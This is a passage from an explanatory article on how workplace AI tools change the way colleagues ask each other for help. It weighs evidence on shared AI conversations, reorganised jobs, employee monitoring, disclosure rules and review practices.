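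Help-seeking also didn't differ significantly between participants whose own employers did and didn't offer AI training, or between remote and office workers. These results are weaker because everyone rated the same invented workplace. Chow and colleagues nevertheless recommend guidance on when a colleague's input is valuable for a task, rather than broad AI training.

They also warn against simply making all AI use visible. In the scenarios, colleagues could already see the problem, so the worker never had to reveal it. A real worker might avoid the shared workspace, or use it for respectable questions and take embarrassing ones to a private chatbot. She might also see no need to ask anyone directly, assuming a colleague with something to add would step in.

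Shared AI conversations can also make it too easy to ask colleagues for help. After a long conversation with AI, a worker can tag a colleague, who then has to read it, work out what matters and decide how to help. If tagging saves the worker three minutes of explaining but the colleague spends ten minutes reading, the team loses seven minutes. Chow and colleagues suggest that the tool could summarise the conversation and help the worker write a clear request before she involves anyone.

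Some teams already use AI where colleagues can see its work. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) reports that 65% of the team's product engineering code changes now go through Claude Tag, an AI tool that Anthropic's staff share in Slack. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes how Asana, which makes work management software, runs AI agents whose work everyone can see. Anthropic sells the AI in both cases. The examples show that a team can do much of its work this way, but not that its members ask each other for more help as a result.

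### Rearranging jobs around AI

Employers can also change people's jobs. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use the firm's AI, Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. However, people who have put effort into reorganising may be inclined to think it was worthwhile, and Anthropic stands to gain if others reorganise around Claude. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose companies for their variety, so the interviews can't show how common any practice is.

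Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, describes several such changes in its account of the interviews, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). One company tried to combine the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester so that one employee could take a product much further alone. Another combined finding new customers, selling to large ones and looking after them after the sale.

Combining jobs removes the handovers between colleagues, including the tedious ones. A designer who also writes the code doesn't have to explain her design to a developer, but she has no developer to tell her that it will be slow to build or hard to maintain.

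In construction, one dull task was also a way to consult colleagues. A project manager used to phone every building site each morning to ask about progress, then turn the answers into a daily report for clients. An AI agent can now do this, which gives the manager time to talk to clients about more important problems. This may well serve the clients better, but the manager talks less with site staff. If the morning call was a foreman's only regular conversation with the manager, he has lost his chance to mention a worry that wasn't on the list of questions.

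A law firm in the study used AI in a way that brought colleagues together. Junior lawyers used to write first drafts of some legal documents alone. Once AI could do this, it was no longer clear how they would learn to recognise a good draft. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review and revise the AI's drafts together. This takes up senior lawyers' time, and juniors may learn to criticise a document better than they learn to write one.

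An engineer at Anthropic described a similar gain in the company's 2025 study of its own staff. Building something, scheduling meetings about it and revising it used to take a couple of weeks. According to Anthropic, this could now happen in a session of a couple of hours, with colleagues commenting as the work changed. Such a session may replace several meetings, so colleagues could spend fewer hours together and still understand each other's work better.

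More recent figures from the same company suggest that people can automate a great deal and still meet often. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the AI agents staff were working with interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Yet *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), the researchers attribute this to engineers now doing more strategic work, which takes more conversation.

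A fast-growing company may need more meetings whatever tools it uses, so AI may not have caused the rise. Engineers there said in 2025 that juniors were bringing them fewer questions, which is compatible with more meetings because a strategy meeting doesn't replace a junior's question about a fault in her code. Juniors have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires, so there may be fewer people to mentor.

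### Why employees may keep their methods private

Where interviewees in *Working with AI* identified a gain from using AI, 55% of uses raised the company's output and 19% cut costs, according to Huxiu. Only 7% directly benefited employees, 6% by making work less tedious or more pleasant and 1% by giving them more time off. If an employer uses all the saved time to increase output, colleagues have none of it to spend with each other.

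Employees can have reasons to hide how they use AI. One executive found that staff didn't want to say that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they hoped to spend the time walking their dogs. At a law firm, a paralegal called Mark refused to tell two partners how he got AI to write better letters than his colleagues did. Two thirds of the companies said that AI had led them to hire less, so employees may reasonably fear that someone will lose a job if they share a method.

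Monitoring may have the same effect. Some supervisors start the day with AI-written reports on each employee's workload and error rate, and can ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour. Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* that Anthropic acknowledges leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. If employees expect managers to use a shared workspace this way, they'll probably take their real questions elsewhere. The participants in the vignette study had no such manager to worry about, so visibility may help less where people don't trust management.

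### How much testing other measures have had

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversations that colleagues can see | Vignette study; some teams use them | People more inclined to ask a colleague |
| AI access for whole teams | Experiment in a workplace | Employees better connected |
| Arranged meetings to share knowledge | Experiment in a workplace, without generative AI | Higher sales that lasted |
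| Joint review of AI drafts | One law firm's practice | Juniors work with seniors on each draft |
| Required review of colleagues' work | Long-standing practice at an online retailer | Lasting skills, but less output from senior staff |
| Disclosure of AI use | Research on how colleagues react | Colleagues judge the person more harshly |
| Planted errors to test staff | Recommendation by Armstrong and Shah | Unknown |

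The INSEAD experiment is the best evidence for giving AI to whole teams, but its comparison teams had no assistant. It therefore didn't test whether teams do better when everyone has the tool than when only a few people do. To test that, a firm would have to give the tool to every member of some teams and to only one or two members of others.

The evidence for arranged meetings is stronger, since the gains in Sandvik and colleagues' experiment with sales staff lasted at least 20 weeks. An employer could adapt the experiment's paired conversations by having each person bring an AI answer they weren't sure about. However, the sellers had no generative AI. A partner's advice might add less for people who already get good suggestions from software, as seemed to happen at Procter & Gamble.

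Disclosure rules are harder to recommend. Chow and colleagues cite Atlassian research in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. A rule that applied to everyone might weaken this stigma, because disclosure would no longer single anyone out. In a workplace suspicious of AI, it might instead give people another reason to avoid each other.

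Rules for checking AI work address what Armstrong and Shah call moral hazard, where an employee can gain by taking a shortcut while others deal with the consequences. For example, she can use AI to produce work that looks impressive but contains errors or hides that she doesn't understand it. Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers introduce random errors or tests and reward staff for vigilance. This could make people read AI drafts more carefully, but they can look for planted errors without speaking to anyone. It might even harm trust if people began to wonder whether a colleague's mistake had been planted.

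Chow and colleagues suggest building a colleague's input into AI-assisted work, much as software developers review each other's code, especially for brainstorming and for novices. This would create more contact. As at the online retailer, such reviews would take up senior staff's time. The work also has to be worth reviewing. Interviewees in *Working with AI* described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that someone had sent to the IT team. Requiring senders to read and shorten AI text before sending it would take them a few minutes and might save their colleagues much more time.

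### Contact that isn't worth saving

An employer who follows all this advice could end up protecting conversations that nobody needs. Chow and colleagues propose moving help-seeking towards matters where people have something distinctive to offer, such as mentoring and perspective, rather than preserving every request for help, partly because of the risk of collaborative overload. If a colleague sneers at every question, the people who stop asking him may be better off. An expert who answers the same question about parental leave for the thirtieth time in a month probably learns nothing from it, and the person asking may prefer an instant answer.

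Replacing lost contact between colleagues also takes time. If a team of eight meets for half an hour every week to make up for the questions its members no longer ask each other, the meeting uses four hours of working time. If its only benefit were to prevent mistakes that each take five hours to fix, it would have to prevent four of them every five weeks to break even. Learning and trust could still justify the meeting, but a manager should consider cancelling it if the team is bored.

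Since people can't always tell which consultations they would miss, a company could try dropping one in some places first. The construction firm, for example, could let the AI agent collect progress reports from half of its sites, chosen at random, and keep the morning calls at the rest. After six months it could compare delays and repeated work between the two groups, and ask foremen whether they had raised problems later than they would have liked. With only ten sites, one bad delay could skew the comparison, so the foremen's answers might be more informative than the totals.
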